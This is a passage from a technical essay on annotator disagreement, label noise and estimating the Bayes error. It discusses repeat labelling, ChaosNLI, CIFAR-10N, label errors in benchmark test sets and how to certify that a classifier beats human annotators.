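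The appropriate reference depends on the application. Whether a tumour is present has a true answer even if doctors disagree, but whether a comment is offensive may not have one answer for all readers. Some recorded labels for offensiveness will still be misclicks, so an evaluator who accepts label variation also needs a way to find mistakes.

### Asking the same annotator twice

An annotator who clicks "not toxic" by mistake will probably give a different answer next time, while one with a settled opinion will probably repeat it. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues used this difference to correct the share of votes each label receives in *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021).

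They define an annotator's primary label for an item as the one the person would give most often if they could label it repeatedly without remembering their earlier answers. If a recorded label differs from the primary label with probability f, two labels by the same person differ with probability r = 2f(1 − f). Solving for f gives

f = (1 − √(1 − 2r))/2

This is the same formula as the two-class lower limit on the Bayes error, because both ask how likely the minority answer must be to produce a given rate of disagreement between two draws. The correction for two classes then replaces a label's observed share p with

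(p − f)/(1 − 2f)

which is the earlier equation for mixtures of mistakes and ambiguity, now with a measured value in place of the unknown mistake rate.

Gordon and colleagues' main dataset, from Google's Jigsaw unit, has 1.8 million online comments that annotators labelled toxic or not, including 100,696 repeat labels. Few comments had enough repeats for their own estimate, so the team grouped comments by how evenly annotators had split. Where 55% to 60% of labels were "toxic", annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which puts f at about 18%. The formula changes a 60/40 split in this group to about 65/35. The comment's contribution to the Bayes error falls from 40% to 35%, so most of the disagreement remains.

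The correction also left much of the disagreement in place across the dataset. Gordon and colleagues scored an ideal classifier, which always gives the majority label, against individual annotators. With raw labels, it identified 41% of the "toxic" labels, and 71% of its "toxic" answers matched the annotator's label. After the correction, these figures rose to 49% and 77%. They obtained the following accuracies for the same classifier on four other datasets.

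| Task | How they estimated f | Average f | Accuracy, raw labels | Accuracy, corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult content on web pages | Repeat labels | 5.4% | 79.1% | 79.5% |
| Credibility of news articles | Patterns across annotators | 30.2% | 49.1% | 62.6% |
| Word senses | Patterns across annotators | 10.0% | 98.7% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10H pictures | Patterns across annotators | 11.4% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

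Three of these datasets have no repeat labels. For them, Gordon and colleagues used a method from recommender systems to predict each person's labels from those of similar people, and counted failed predictions as departures from the primary label. On the adult-content data, this method estimated f at 22.6%, while the method based on repeat labels estimated it at 5.4%. The higher estimate raised the corrected accuracy to 83.5% and lowered the implied Bayes error from 20.5% to 16.5%. The corrected figures for the three datasets without repeat labels therefore deserve less trust.

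Gordon and colleagues also checked the correction on 2,662 cases in which someone had labelled the same Jigsaw comment at least three times. They took each person's most frequent answer as the primary label and measured the ideal classifier's accuracy against these labels. The correction closed only 27.4% of the gap between that accuracy and the accuracy measured with one random label per person.

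A larger problem is that annotators can change their answers without having made a mistake. In the ambiguous task, suppose that each annotator sees both readings and chooses again each time, with the same 90/10 odds. They will contradict themselves on 18% of items, f will be 10%, and the correction will turn the 90/10 split into 100/0, removing all the disagreement even though all of it came from ambiguity. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge this problem, writing that a fact-checker who changes their verdict on an article has probably focused on a different part of it rather than made a mistake.

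Repeat labels can also miss real mistakes, because someone who has misunderstood the guidelines will be consistently wrong.

| Situation | Do different people disagree? | Does one person change their answer? | How the correction treats it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional misclicks | Yes | Yes | As noise, correctly |
| Each person is torn between two valid labels | Yes | Yes | As noise, incorrectly |
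| People have different, stable opinions | Yes | No | As real disagreement, correctly |
| Some people have misread the guidelines | Yes | No | As real disagreement, incorrectly |
| Everyone has the same misconception | No | No | Does not detect it |

Having annotators label the same items more than once separates disagreement between annotators from inconsistency within each annotator. Disagreement corresponds to ambiguity, and inconsistency to mistakes, only when annotators have settled opinions and understand the task.

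### Collecting many labels per item

Natural language inference has some of the most detailed data on disagreement. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) recruited 50 people to judge each of 500 pairs of statements. People moved a slider to show how likely the second statement was, given the first, instead of choosing a class. Removing unreliable annotators and unusable answers left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 ratings each.

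The researchers reasoned that if each pair had one true rating and people differed only through noise, the ratings would form a single bell curve. For each pair, they held back ten ratings and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single curve and one that could use several. They then compared how well each model predicted the held-back ratings. Most pairs needed only one curve, but 20% had a substantial second one. When the models differed, the one with more curves usually predicted the new ratings better, so the second group of opinions was not just a chance pattern in the first sample.

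The slider can show whether ratings cluster around one value or several, which two-class labels cannot. The conclusion also assumes that mistakes scatter around the true rating. If a quarter of the annotators misread the same word in the same way, they would produce a second peak too. The result is therefore good evidence that the disagreement is reproducible, but weaker evidence that both opinions are valid.

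Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that people disagreed more when they saw more context. The average variance of the ratings rose from 0.34 for single words to 0.41 for full sentences and 0.56 for whole paragraphs. In one example, people largely agreed that boating may or may not involve picnicking. When they read a paragraph about boating on a particular canal, one group decided that the text ruled picnicking out, while a smaller group did not.

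Longer texts also demand more attention, so some of the extra variance may be carelessness. But the advantage of using several curves also grew between words and sentences, which random carelessness would not explain. The extra variance is consistent with the rule that extra information cannot raise the Bayes error, because that rule applies to a fixed reference label, and the annotators gave different labels after reading more. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) distinguish items that are ambiguous for lack of context from disagreements due to different perspectives or an underspecified task, and propose a different remedy for each.

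*What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?* (Nie, Zhou and Bansal, 2020) introduced ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 labels for each of 4,645 items. For two-thirds of the items, taken from the widely used SNLI and MNLI collections, only three of the five original annotators had chosen the majority label. The new majority label differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items.

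Some of these changes show how unreliable a majority vote of five annotators can be. Three of the five original annotators thought a woman wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new annotators said this did not follow. The new annotators were still divided on other items, splitting 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety".

A separate group of 100 people labelled a sample of 200 items from each collection. Their majority label matched the first group's on 94% of the SNLI items and 86% of the MNLI items, and the share of people choosing each label was also similar. This confirms that 100 labels measure the shares well, but not that the minority labels are valid, because a task with careless annotators would give equally repeatable shares.

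The quality checks in ChaosNLI are more useful for finding mistakes. Nie and colleagues warn that majority voting and annotator agreement can't be used to check quality on a task where people may validly differ. They instead built a set of clear items on which more than 95% of 50 earlier annotators had agreed. New annotators had to pass a test on five of them, and about 40% of the candidates for SNLI and MNLI failed. Clear items also made up about a tenth of the later work, and Nie and colleagues blocked anyone whose accuracy on them fell below 75%.

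The remaining annotators' accuracy on clear items levelled off at around 92%, so they still gave an unexpected answer about 8% of the time. At that rate, mistakes alone could explain the seven dissenting votes on the woman with headphones, but not the even split on the parachute.

The same error rate would have little effect on a contested two-class item, turning a true 62/38 split into about 60/40. This calculation assumes people make mistakes equally often on clear and contested items. They probably make more on contested ones, but we can't estimate how many more from the clear items.

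### Asking annotators to judge their own labels

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to identify individual mistakes by asking annotators for their reasons. Four annotators trained in computational linguistics labelled 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI and wrote a sentence to explain each label. They could give an item more than one label. At least a month later, they read all the explanations, including their own, without names attached and judged whether each made sense for its label.

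Weber-Genzel and colleagues counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own explanation for it. By this rule, 129 of the 878 different labels were errors, and 38% of the items had at least one. Removing the errors lowered the average number of labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, which left much of the variation.

The result depends on who judges the labels. If a label instead needed approval from at least two of the other three annotators, the average fell to 1.28 labels per item. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 after self-judgment and to 0.69 after peer judgment. Some of this increase is automatic, because removing labels that people reject leaves labels they are more likely to agree on.

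In one item, the text says newspaper inserts might cost as little as five or six cents, and the statement says they can cost as much as $5. One annotator labeled this a contradiction but later rejected their own reasoning, which two of the other three annotators accepted. The label is an error by the study's definition, though it would be valid if judged by peer approval.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tested how well methods using simpler information could identify the errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious. The score below is average precision, which would be 100 if all the errors came first.

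| Basis for the ranking | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Random order | 14.7 |
| GPT-4's ratings of the explanations | 31.3 |
| Number of votes from ChaosNLI's 100 annotators | 32.5 |
| Number of votes from the four annotators | 40.8 |
| Number of approvals from the other annotators | 46.5 |

Label counts are more useful here than the comparison of the careless and ambiguous tasks might suggest. A label that few people choose is more likely to be a mistake, so counts can help decide which labels to check first. But they leave many errors mixed in with valid minority labels, and 100 crowdworkers' votes were less informative than three trained people's opinions of the explanations. (GPT-4 is a 2023 language model, so its score says little about what current models could do.)

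The four annotators' votes and approvals may also have had an advantage, because what counts as an error depends on what these same four people accepted. They may share standards that the crowdworkers do not.

Chew and colleagues used the same judgments to model whether a judge accepts an explanation. They found large differences between items and between judges, and smaller ones between particular pairs of people. Their estimates imply that on a typical item, an average judge would accept about 91% of explanations, a judge one standard deviation stricter would accept about 76%, and a judge one standard deviation more lenient would accept 97%. The number of "errors" in such a dataset can therefore depend heavily on how strict the judges are.

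Chew and colleagues also found that annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items, even though those labels differed from the consensus far more often. The difference from the consensus is partly circular, because they identified ambiguous items from the annotation patterns. They conclude that the data fit a model with individual truths better than one with a single shared truth. The evidence for this is limited, because there were only four judges and differences between items were almost as large as differences between judges. They also warn that stable patterns of agreement between people could reflect shared shortcuts or unequal expertise instead of equally valid views. To help separate these explanations, they recommend collecting repeat labels from the same people, along with information about the annotators.

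### Discussion and adjudication

Annotators can also discuss the items they disagree on, or a specialist can decide the label. If one doctor missed a small fracture, a colleague can point to it and the disagreement may end. If the image is too blurred to show whether the bone is fractured, discussion should not produce a confident answer.

Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied crowdworkers discussing their disagreements on one objective and one subjective task. They cite earlier evidence that exchanging arguments can produce more accurate answers than combining votes, but they found that some cases were harder to resolve than others. Whether discussion resolves a disagreement is therefore a clue to its cause, but not a reliable one. People may give way to a confident or senior colleague without learning anything new about the item,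 and two people with different standards may never agree about an item that each finds clear.

Adjudication by medical specialists also makes the Bayes error harder to estimate, because it usually leaves one final label per item, which hides any remaining doubt. A hospital could measure that doubt by comparing the labels of two independent panels, as with majority votes. If individual doctors disagree on 18% of scans but the panels' final labels differ on only 4%, the Bayes error for predicting a panel's label is between 2% and 4%. Comparing the two disagreement rates shows how much disagreement adjudication removes, but not whether it corrects mistakes or imposes a convention.

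Treating a specialist's label as the truth also distorts estimates of other people's mistakes. Walter and Irwig warn against assuming that a senior clinician is always right in medical measurement. Suppose that a senior doctor is wrong on 5% of two-class cases and a junior doctor on 10%, independently. The junior appears to be wrong on 14% when scored against the senior's labels, because the comparison also counts cases where only the senior was wrong. If the junior has instead learned to make all of the senior's mistakes, and also makes an equal number of other mistakes, the measured error is 5%, half the true rate.

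## Can a model trained and tested on noisy labels be more accurate than its annotators?

A model can be more accurate than the people who labelled its training data if their mistakes are scattered enough to average out. If annotators tend to make the same mistake on the same kind of item, the model learns the mistake and gets credit for it on a test set labelled by similar people.

### Three kinds of label noise

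Researchers use "clean label" for the label they want to predict and "noisy label" for the recorded label. They sort label noise into types by what the chance of a mistake depends on.

With symmetric noise, every label has the same probability ρ of being wrong, and all the wrong labels are equally likely. Misclicks produce roughly this kind of noise. With class-dependent noise, the error rates depend only on the item's true class. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of annotators who label wolves as huskies at a roughly constant rate, whatever the background or angle of the picture. With item-dependent noise, the error rate varies from item to item. For example, annotators may mislabel a blurry X-ray more often than a clear one. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) points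 out that the two simpler kinds treat all items of a class alike, although in practice the risk of a wrong label often depends on the item.

### Symmetric noise preserves the best classifier

Suppose that there are two classes and that each clean label flips with probability ρ, which is below one half. The probability of a recorded class 1 follows from the same calculation as for the earlier mixtures of mistakes and ambiguity:

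η̃(x) = (1 − ρ)η(x) + ρ(1 − η(x)) = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)η(x)

This is above one half exactly when η(x) is, so the best classifier for the noisy labels is also the best one for the clean labels. Its error on an item is the smaller of η̃ and 1 − η̃, which equals ρ + (1 − 2ρ) times the smaller of η and 1 − η. Averaging over the items gives the Bayes error against noisy labels:

R̃* = ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R*

The same linear relation applies to every classifier. A classifier with clean error R disagrees with the noisy label if it is right and the label flipped, or if it is wrong and the label did not flip. Its noisy error is therefore (1 − R)ρ + R(1 − ρ), or ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R.

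In the careless task described earlier, every item has one correct label and annotators get 10% of them wrong.

| | True accuracy | Score against one annotator's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Another annotator | 90% | 82% |
| Model with 2% true error | 98% | 88.4% |
| Perfect model | 100% | 90% |

The model in the middle row makes a fifth as many mistakes as the annotators, even though its score of 88.4% against the noisy labels is lower than the annotators' 90% accuracy against the true labels. The comparable figure for an annotator is 82%, which is what another annotator scores against the same noisy labels. Under symmetric noise, a model is more accurate than the annotators against the true labels exactly when its score exceeds their agreement rate.

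An evaluator who knows ρ can recover the true error by subtracting ρ from the noisy error and dividing by 1 − 2ρ. For the model above, that is (11.6% − 10%)/0.8, or 2%. But the result is sensitive to ρ. An evaluator who believed ρ was 9% would get 3.2%, and one who believed it was 11% would get 0.8%.

Ranking models doesn't require knowing ρ, because the line slopes upwards. Diochnos (2026) explains in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* that random noise therefore preserves the expected order of classifiers, so a learner can look for the one with the fewest errors on the noisy data. However, noise multiplies the gap between two classifiers by 1 − 2ρ, so detecting it takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ρ)² times as many items, which is about 1.6 times as many at 10% noise and 25 times as many at 40%.

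This also affects how best to spend an annotation budget. Suppose a team can afford 3,000 test labels, with 10% noise. It could label 3,000 items once, or label 1,000 items three times and take the majority, which would cut the noise to 2.8%. Single labels shrink the measured accuracy gap between two models to 80% of its true size, while majority labels shrink it only to 94%. But the larger sample has 42% less random error, so the ratio of gap to random error is almost 50% higher with single labels. Single labels are therefore better for deciding which model is more accurate, though majority labels give a closer estimate of each model's accuracy.

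With K classes, the factor 1 − 2ρ becomes 1 − ρK/(K − 1), and the best classifier stays the same as long as the correct label remains the most common one. With ten classes, this holds even at 80% noise, since 20% of the labels are correct and each wrong label accounts for only about 9%.

### Mistakes that depend on the class

Angluin and Laird proposed the symmetric model for two classes in 1988, and later theorists asked how far its good behaviour extends. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, analysed two classes with different flip rates. Suppose that radiologists miss 30% of abnormal scans but never call a normal scan abnormal. A scan with a 60% chance of being abnormal then has only a 42% chance of being labelled so. The best prediction of the recorded label is "normal", while the best prediction of the truth is "abnormal". If the flip rates are ρ₁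 for class 1 and ρ₂ for class 2, the best classifier for the noisy labels chooses class 1 when

η(x) > (1/2 − ρ₂)/(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂)

In the example, the threshold rises from 50% to 71%, which affects only doubtful items. If every item has one correct label, the best classifier stays the same as long as both flip rates are below 50%.

Natarajan and colleagues showed that a learner can correct the threshold by weighting the two kinds of training mistake differently. In the example, missing a recorded "abnormal" should have a weight of 0.65 and missing a recorded "normal" a weight of 0.35. The weighted error on the noisy labels is then again a linear function of the clean error. On artificial data, their methods reached over 88% accuracy with 40% of the training labels corrupted.

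Their theory assumes the flip rates are known, though in practice a developer can tune the weight on held-out data. Menon, Van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, showed that a learner can also estimate the rates from the corrupted data alone. This estimate requires an extra assumption, for example that some items certainly belong to each class, because label counts can't separate mistakes from ambiguity.

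### Mistakes that depend on the item

Item-dependent noise does not always change the best classifier. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, considered a flip rate f(x) that varies between items but is the same for both classes. In that case

η̃(x) − 1/2 = (1 − 2f(x))(η(x) − 1/2)

If f(x), the chance that an annotator mislabels item x, is below 50% on every item, the noise moves each class probability towards one half but never past it, so the best classifier stays the same. But noisy error is no longer a linear function of clean error. A model's mistake on an item adds 1 − 2f(x) to its noisy error, so mistakes count for less on items that annotators also find hard.

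This can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose annotators are always right about easy scans and wrong about 40% of hard ones. Model A mislabels 3% of all scans, all of them easy, and Model B mislabels 5%, all of them hard. Compared with a perfect model, A loses 3 points on the noisy test and B loses 5 × (0.6 − 0.4), or 1 point, so B scores higher despite making more mistakes.

Only the 50% threshold stays the same under this kind of noise. A clinic that wants to flag every scan with at least a 10% chance of being abnormal would need to compare each scan's probability of being labelled abnormal with a different cut-off, 0.1 + 0.8f(x). Menon and colleagues conclude that their result does not extend to measures such as the F-measure.

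The damage is worse where most annotators are wrong. If 60% of them call a kind of truck a car, "car" is the best prediction of the noisy label, and more data of the same kind only makes a model more likely to predict it. *Label Noise* (Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the noisy labels reveal about each item's true class. With two classes, the measure is (η̃ − 1/2)/(η − 1/2), or zero if that is negative, where η is the probability that the item belongs to class 1 and η̃ is the probability that an annotator assigns it to class 1. For an item that certainly belongs to class 1, the measure is 0.4 if 70% of annotators say so, 0.1 if 55% do, and zero if 45% do.

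Zhu and colleagues prove that in the worst case no learning algorithm can avoid extra error on items with no signal, however much noisy data it has. *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise* (2023) likewise derives a minimum error proportional to the noise level. Zhu and colleagues also prove that training as if the labels were clean is close to the best possible strategy in the worst case. Elaborate corrections can do much better only if they use other information or assumptions about the noise.

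### What human mistakes look like

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected the data needed to compare these models with real annotators in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk to label the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, with three people labelling each picture. They called the resulting dataset CIFAR-10N and treated the original CIFAR-10 labels as correct. By that standard, single annotators were wrong on about 18% of the pictures, and the majority vote of three was wrong on 9.0%. At least one of the three annotators was wrong on 40.2%.

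These figures show that the mistakes cluster on certain pictures. If annotators had erred independently at the same rate on every picture, all three would have been right about 55.8% of the time, and in fact they were right on 59.8%. The majority vote would have been wrong on only about 6%. The clearest sign is how often all three gave the same wrong label. The published percentages imply about 240 such pictures, while independent, symmetric mistakes would produce three or four. (Some of the 240 may be pictures with a wrong original label.)

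Wei and colleagues found that most mistakes were between similar classes, such as trucks and cars, or one animal and another. To test whether class-dependent noise could explain this, they used a neural network to divide the images in each class into five groups by similarity. They compared the human error rates in each group with those of artificial labels that had the same overall rate of confusion between each pair of classes. The human error rates varied far more between groups than they would under class-dependent noise (p < 10⁻³⁵).

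Item-dependent mistakes also reduced accuracy more. A standard network was 4.5 to 6 points less accurate when trained on single annotators' labels than when trained on the artificial labels, and 9 points less accurate when trained on the worst of the three labels for each picture. Wei and colleagues observed that networks memorised human mistakes more readily, which they attribute to people making them on misleading or ambiguous pictures.

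The table compares the accuracy of the training labels with how accurately models trained on them predict CIFAR-10's original test labels. The last row covers CIFAR-100N, a companion dataset with 100 classes and one annotator per picture. The last column shows the result of the best method in the paper's main comparison, where most of the methods were designed for noisy labels.

| Training labels | Labels correct | Standard training | Best method |
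|---|---|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 labels | 100% | 92.9% | 95.4% |
| Majority of three annotators | 91.0% | 87.8% | 95.3% |
| One annotator | 82.3% | 85.5% | 95.2% |
| Worst of three labels | 59.8% | 77.7% | 92.7% |
| One annotator, CIFAR-100N | 59.8% | 55.5% | 71.1% |

With standard training, the model was more accurate than single annotators on CIFAR-10 but less accurate than their majority vote. On CIFAR-100N, it was less accurate than a single annotator. The best methods were more accurate than the labels in every case. One of them, DivideMix, picks out the pictures whose labels are probably wrong and treats them as unlabelled. On CIFAR-10, it was almost as accurate when trained on one annotator's label per picture as when trained on the original labels.

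The comparison is not entirely fair to the annotators, because they saw shrunken pictures, while the original labels behave as if someone had assigned them to full-size ones. Some of the "mistakes" in CIFAR-100N are also correct descriptions. For example, the official label for a photograph of a man holding a flatfish is "flatfish", but annotators tended to choose "man".

### When models surpass their teachers and when they copy them

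*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* cites a 1970 paper by Goldberg, which found that a simple model trained to mimic experts' predictions could be more accurate than the experts.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found the same effect in chess in *Transcendence*. They trained a language-model-style network only to imitate the moves in recorded games, and it sometimes played better than every player in its training data. They prove that this can result from low-temperature sampling, in which the network nearly always plays the move it assigns the highest probability, instead of choosing moves in proportion to their probabilities. If players blunder in different ways, the most probable move is often better than a typical player's choice, much as a majority vote is often more accurate than a typical voter.

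Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this "skill denoising" and distinguish it from two other routes, "skill selection" and "skill generalization". The theory of symmetric noise describes denoising. Selection can help when different people know different things, and generalization can help when a model combines what they know to answer questions that none of them could. In the paper's experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the training data helped a model surpass its sources.

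A model copies its annotators' mistakes when most of them make the same mistakes in a pattern the model can recognise. Consider two tasks in which every item has one correct label and each annotator is wrong on 10% of items. In the first, the mistakes are symmetric. In the second, annotators err only on one recognisable kind of item, which makes up 12.5% of the data and which 80% of them get wrong. With unlimited training data, a model learns whichever label is more likely to be recorded for each item.

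| | Scattered mistakes | Concentrated mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators' true accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 82% | 96% |
| Model's score against one annotator's labels | 90% | 97.5% |
| Model's true accuracy | 100% | 87.5% |

In both tasks the model scores higher than the agreement rate, but in the second it is less accurate than its annotators. It gets every difficult item wrong, while one in five annotators gets any given one right. It still scores higher because it reproduces the majority's mistake more consistently than the annotators do.

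*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) estimates how much the pattern of label errors matters when a language model supplies the labels. A second language model, from a different family, gave a different answer on 37 of 1,065 test items, or 3.5%. Based on experiments with added noise, the paper estimates that symmetric noise at this rate would lower the trained classifier's accuracy by 0.1 points, and swaps between easily confused labels would lower it by 1.3 points. The paper compared 33 of the real disagreements with both patterns and found them somewhat more like the swaps, but the sample is too small to say much more.

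### Errors in test sets

Wrong labels in a test set are a separate problem, because better training cannot remove them. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for them in ten widely used datasets of images, text and sound. They used a method called confident learning to flag items where a trained model's predictions conflicted with the given label. Five Mechanical Turk workers then judged each flagged item, except in the two largest datasets, where only a sample was judged. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers accepted it.

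They estimated error rates from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (quick sketches), with an average of 3.3%. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had 2,916 errors among the 50,000 pictures commonly used for testing, or 5.8%.

Many of these errors are partly due to ambiguity, with no clear right label to replace the given one. Workers settled on a different label for 1,428 of the ImageNet pictures. For the other 1,488, they thought that both labels applied or that neither did, or they reached no majority. In IMDB, a set of film reviews, workers reached no majority on 552 of the 725 errors.

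The program also missed some errors. When experts examined 1,000 ImageNet pictures that it had not flagged, they found problems with 16%, which suggests that about 20% of all the labels are questionable. Most of the problem pictures fit more than one label or none. Only 3.2% of the unflagged pictures had a clear replacement label.

Northcutt and colleagues then compared 34 ImageNet models on the original and the corrected labels. The ranking barely changed on the full test set but nearly reversed on the 1,428 clearly mislabelled pictures. The large network NASNet fell from first place on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The researchers suggest that larger models have learned the systematic errors in the labels, or that developers have favoured designs that happen to reproduce them.

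Part of the reversal follows from how the subset was chosen. No model can match both the original and the corrected label of a picture, so the more labels a model matches in one set, the fewer it can match in the other. The program that flagged the ImageNet pictures relied on the predictions of a ResNet-50, and a picture entered the subset only if people preferred the program's suggestion to the original label. This gave ResNet-50 an advantage on the corrected labels, where it rose from 20th to second. ResNet-18, a smaller version of the same network, may have shared that advantage. But the larger models reproduced wrong labels more often on pictures they had not trained on, which random labeling mistakes would not explain.

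To see when this would affect the choice of model, Northcutt and colleagues removed correctly labelled pictures from the test set at random, which raised the share of mislabelled ones. When that share reached about 9%, up from 2.9%, ResNet-18 became more accurate than ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, although ResNet-50 still scored higher on the original ones. The simulation assumes that the additional errors in a noisier dataset would be of the same kind as those already in the test set.

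Errors in test labels matter most when models are nearly perfect. On ImageNet, a model that gave the right answer for all 1,428 clearly mislabelled pictures could score at most 97.1% on the original labels. It could score higher only by reproducing some of the labelling mistakes.

### Certifying that a model is more accurate than people

It is hard to show that a model is more accurate than its annotators when the labels they supplied contain mistakes. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* proposes a method that doesn't require the true labels. The method calculates an upper limit on the annotators' average accuracy and a lower limit on the model's accuracy. If the lower limit is above the upper limit, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

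The upper limit assumes that annotators' correctness is positively correlated, so that one annotator is at least as likely as usual to be right when another is right. Let two annotators have true accuracies a₁ and a₂. Whenever both are right they agree, so

A ≥ P(both right) ≥ a₁ × a₂

If the two annotators are equally accurate, neither's accuracy can exceed √A. In the random-draw model, √A is the upper limit on the best possible accuracy, but here it limits people's accuracy against an unknown truth. If annotators differ in skill, √A can be slightly lower than their average accuracy. For example, when one annotator is always right and another guesses between two classes, they agree half the time, so √A is 70.7%, but their average accuracy is 75%. Counting each annotator's agreement with themselves as 100%, as described earlier, corrects the limit.

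The lower limit on the model's true accuracy is its ordinary test score, measured against the annotators' aggregated label, such as a majority vote. This assumes that when the aggregated label is wrong, the model is at least as likely to give the true label as any particular wrong one. On those items, the model therefore matches the aggregated label no more often than it gives the true one. On the remaining items, the model is correct exactly when it matches the aggregated label, so its overall test score is no higher than its true accuracy.

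In the careless task with five annotators, the stricter upper limit on the annotators' accuracy is 92.5%, while their true accuracy is 90%. A model with 2% true error would match their majority vote on 97.2% of items, which is above the limit and so would show that the model is more accurate than the average annotator. The same model would match a single annotator's labels on only 88.4% of items, which is too low to show this.

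The paper tested the assumptions on two artificial tasks with known answers. Ten annotators named the most common colour in 100 images of scattered objects and the most common shape in another 100. Their correctness was positively correlated in both tasks, though not strongly. On the colour task, an annotator was right 83.6% of the time overall and 85.0% of the time when another annotator was right. The models were also right more than half the time when the annotators' combined answer was wrong.

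The paper then applied the method to models published from 2015 to 2020 on two language tasks, sentiment classification on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) and natural language inference on SNLI. SST consists of phrases from film reviews, with two or five classes of sentiment.

| Task | Annotators' limit, √A | Stricter limit | Best model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST, five classes | 66.0% | 79.0% | 59.1% |
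| SST, two classes | 93.9% | 96.0% | 97.1% |
| SNLI | 87.9% | 90.4% | 91.9% |

The best models on the last two tasks exceeded both limits. After allowing for sampling error, the paper reports 99.99% confidence that the model is better than the average annotator for SNLI, but only 62% for two-class SST, which has 1,821 test items. These figures use √A as the limit, which is reasonable if each label comes from a random member of a large pool. With the stricter limit, the same formula gives about 70% confidence for SNLI and none for SST.

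Shared mistakes increase agreement and so raise the annotators' upper limit. This effect alone would make the test harder to pass, but shared mistakes can also violate the second assumption, because a model trained on the same annotators' labels may repeat them. In the earlier example with concentrated mistakes, the agreement rate is 96%, so the annotators' limit is 98%. The model matches the majority of a large panel on every item, so it would count as superhuman under this method, with an accuracy of 100%, although its true accuracy is 87.5%, below the annotators' 90%.

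The artificial tasks do not test for this problem, because their models learned from computer-generated images with known contents and could not have picked up annotators' habits. The models for SST and SNLI did learn from human labels. The paper acknowledges that its assumptions can fail, for instance if annotators collude, and recommends collecting some true answers to check those assumptions. The true answers should include items where the model and the annotators agree, because checking only their disagreements would miss every mistake they share.

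## How can the Bayes error be estimated from several labels per item?

An agreement rate gives only a range for the Bayes error because it does not show how disagreement is spread across items. With several labels per item, an evaluator can see that spread and estimate R* as a single number. The calculation is simple, but the estimate is usually too low when items have few labels. It can also be far too high if the annotators worked under different conditions from the people who supplied the reference labels.

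### The direct estimator

For two classes, Ishida and colleagues estimate the Bayes error by averaging the smaller class probability over a sample of n items with soft labels η̂_i:

R̂ = (1/n) × Σ min(η̂_i, 1 − η̂_i)

Each item contributes one number, the probability of its less likely class, and whoever supplies the number need not say which class that is. A hospital could therefore collect doctors' confidence in their diagnoses and estimate R* without storing any patient data. Ishida and colleagues also derive a version for data that cover only one class, such as records of people who have a disease, but it requires knowing how common that class is overall.

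If the soft labels are the exact class probabilities, the estimate is right on average and converges quickly as items are added. With 1,000 items, it is within 2.1 percentage points of R* at least 95% of the time, whether the items are short texts or large images. On four artificial tasks with known class probabilities, Ishida and colleagues obtained fairly accurate estimates from few items, while a small neural network needed many more before its test error came close to R*. When they put the network's own probabilities into the formula, the estimate was too low on three of the four tasks, because neural networks tend to be overconfident.

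The comparison favours the direct estimator, which was given exact class probabilities. Real soft labels come from a limited number of annotators, which changes the result.

### Why few labels give a low estimate

Suppose five annotators label a doubtful film review, and each picks the likelier label with probability 0.7. About 16% of the time, at least three pick the less likely label. If exactly three do, that label's share is 60%, but the formula uses the other label's 40% because it is smaller. Over many such reviews, the formula gives an average of 25.4%, although the unavoidable error is 30%. For the whole collection of film reviews, it gives 8.2% instead of 11%.

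With one label per item, every share is 0 or 1, so the estimate is zero. With two or three labels, it is half the disagreement rate, as shown earlier. The table continues the calculation for the even and mixed datasets, in which annotators agree 80% of the time. It also includes the error of a held-out vote, which predicts each label from the majority of the item's other labels and guesses if they tie.

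| Labels per item | Even dataset, plug-in | Even dataset, held-out vote | Mixed dataset, plug-in | Mixed dataset, held-out vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | – | 0% | – |
| 2 or 3 | 10.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 11.0% | 14.0% | 12.5% | 20.0% |
| 10 | 11.3% | 11.4% | 15.1% | 20.0% |
| 50 | 11.3% | 11.3% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| True Bayes error | 11.3% | 11.3% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The plug-in estimate is too low on average and the held-out vote's error is too high or exactly right, so computing both gives a range for R*. With five labels per item, the range is 11.0% to 14.0% for the even dataset and 12.5% to 20% for the mixed one.

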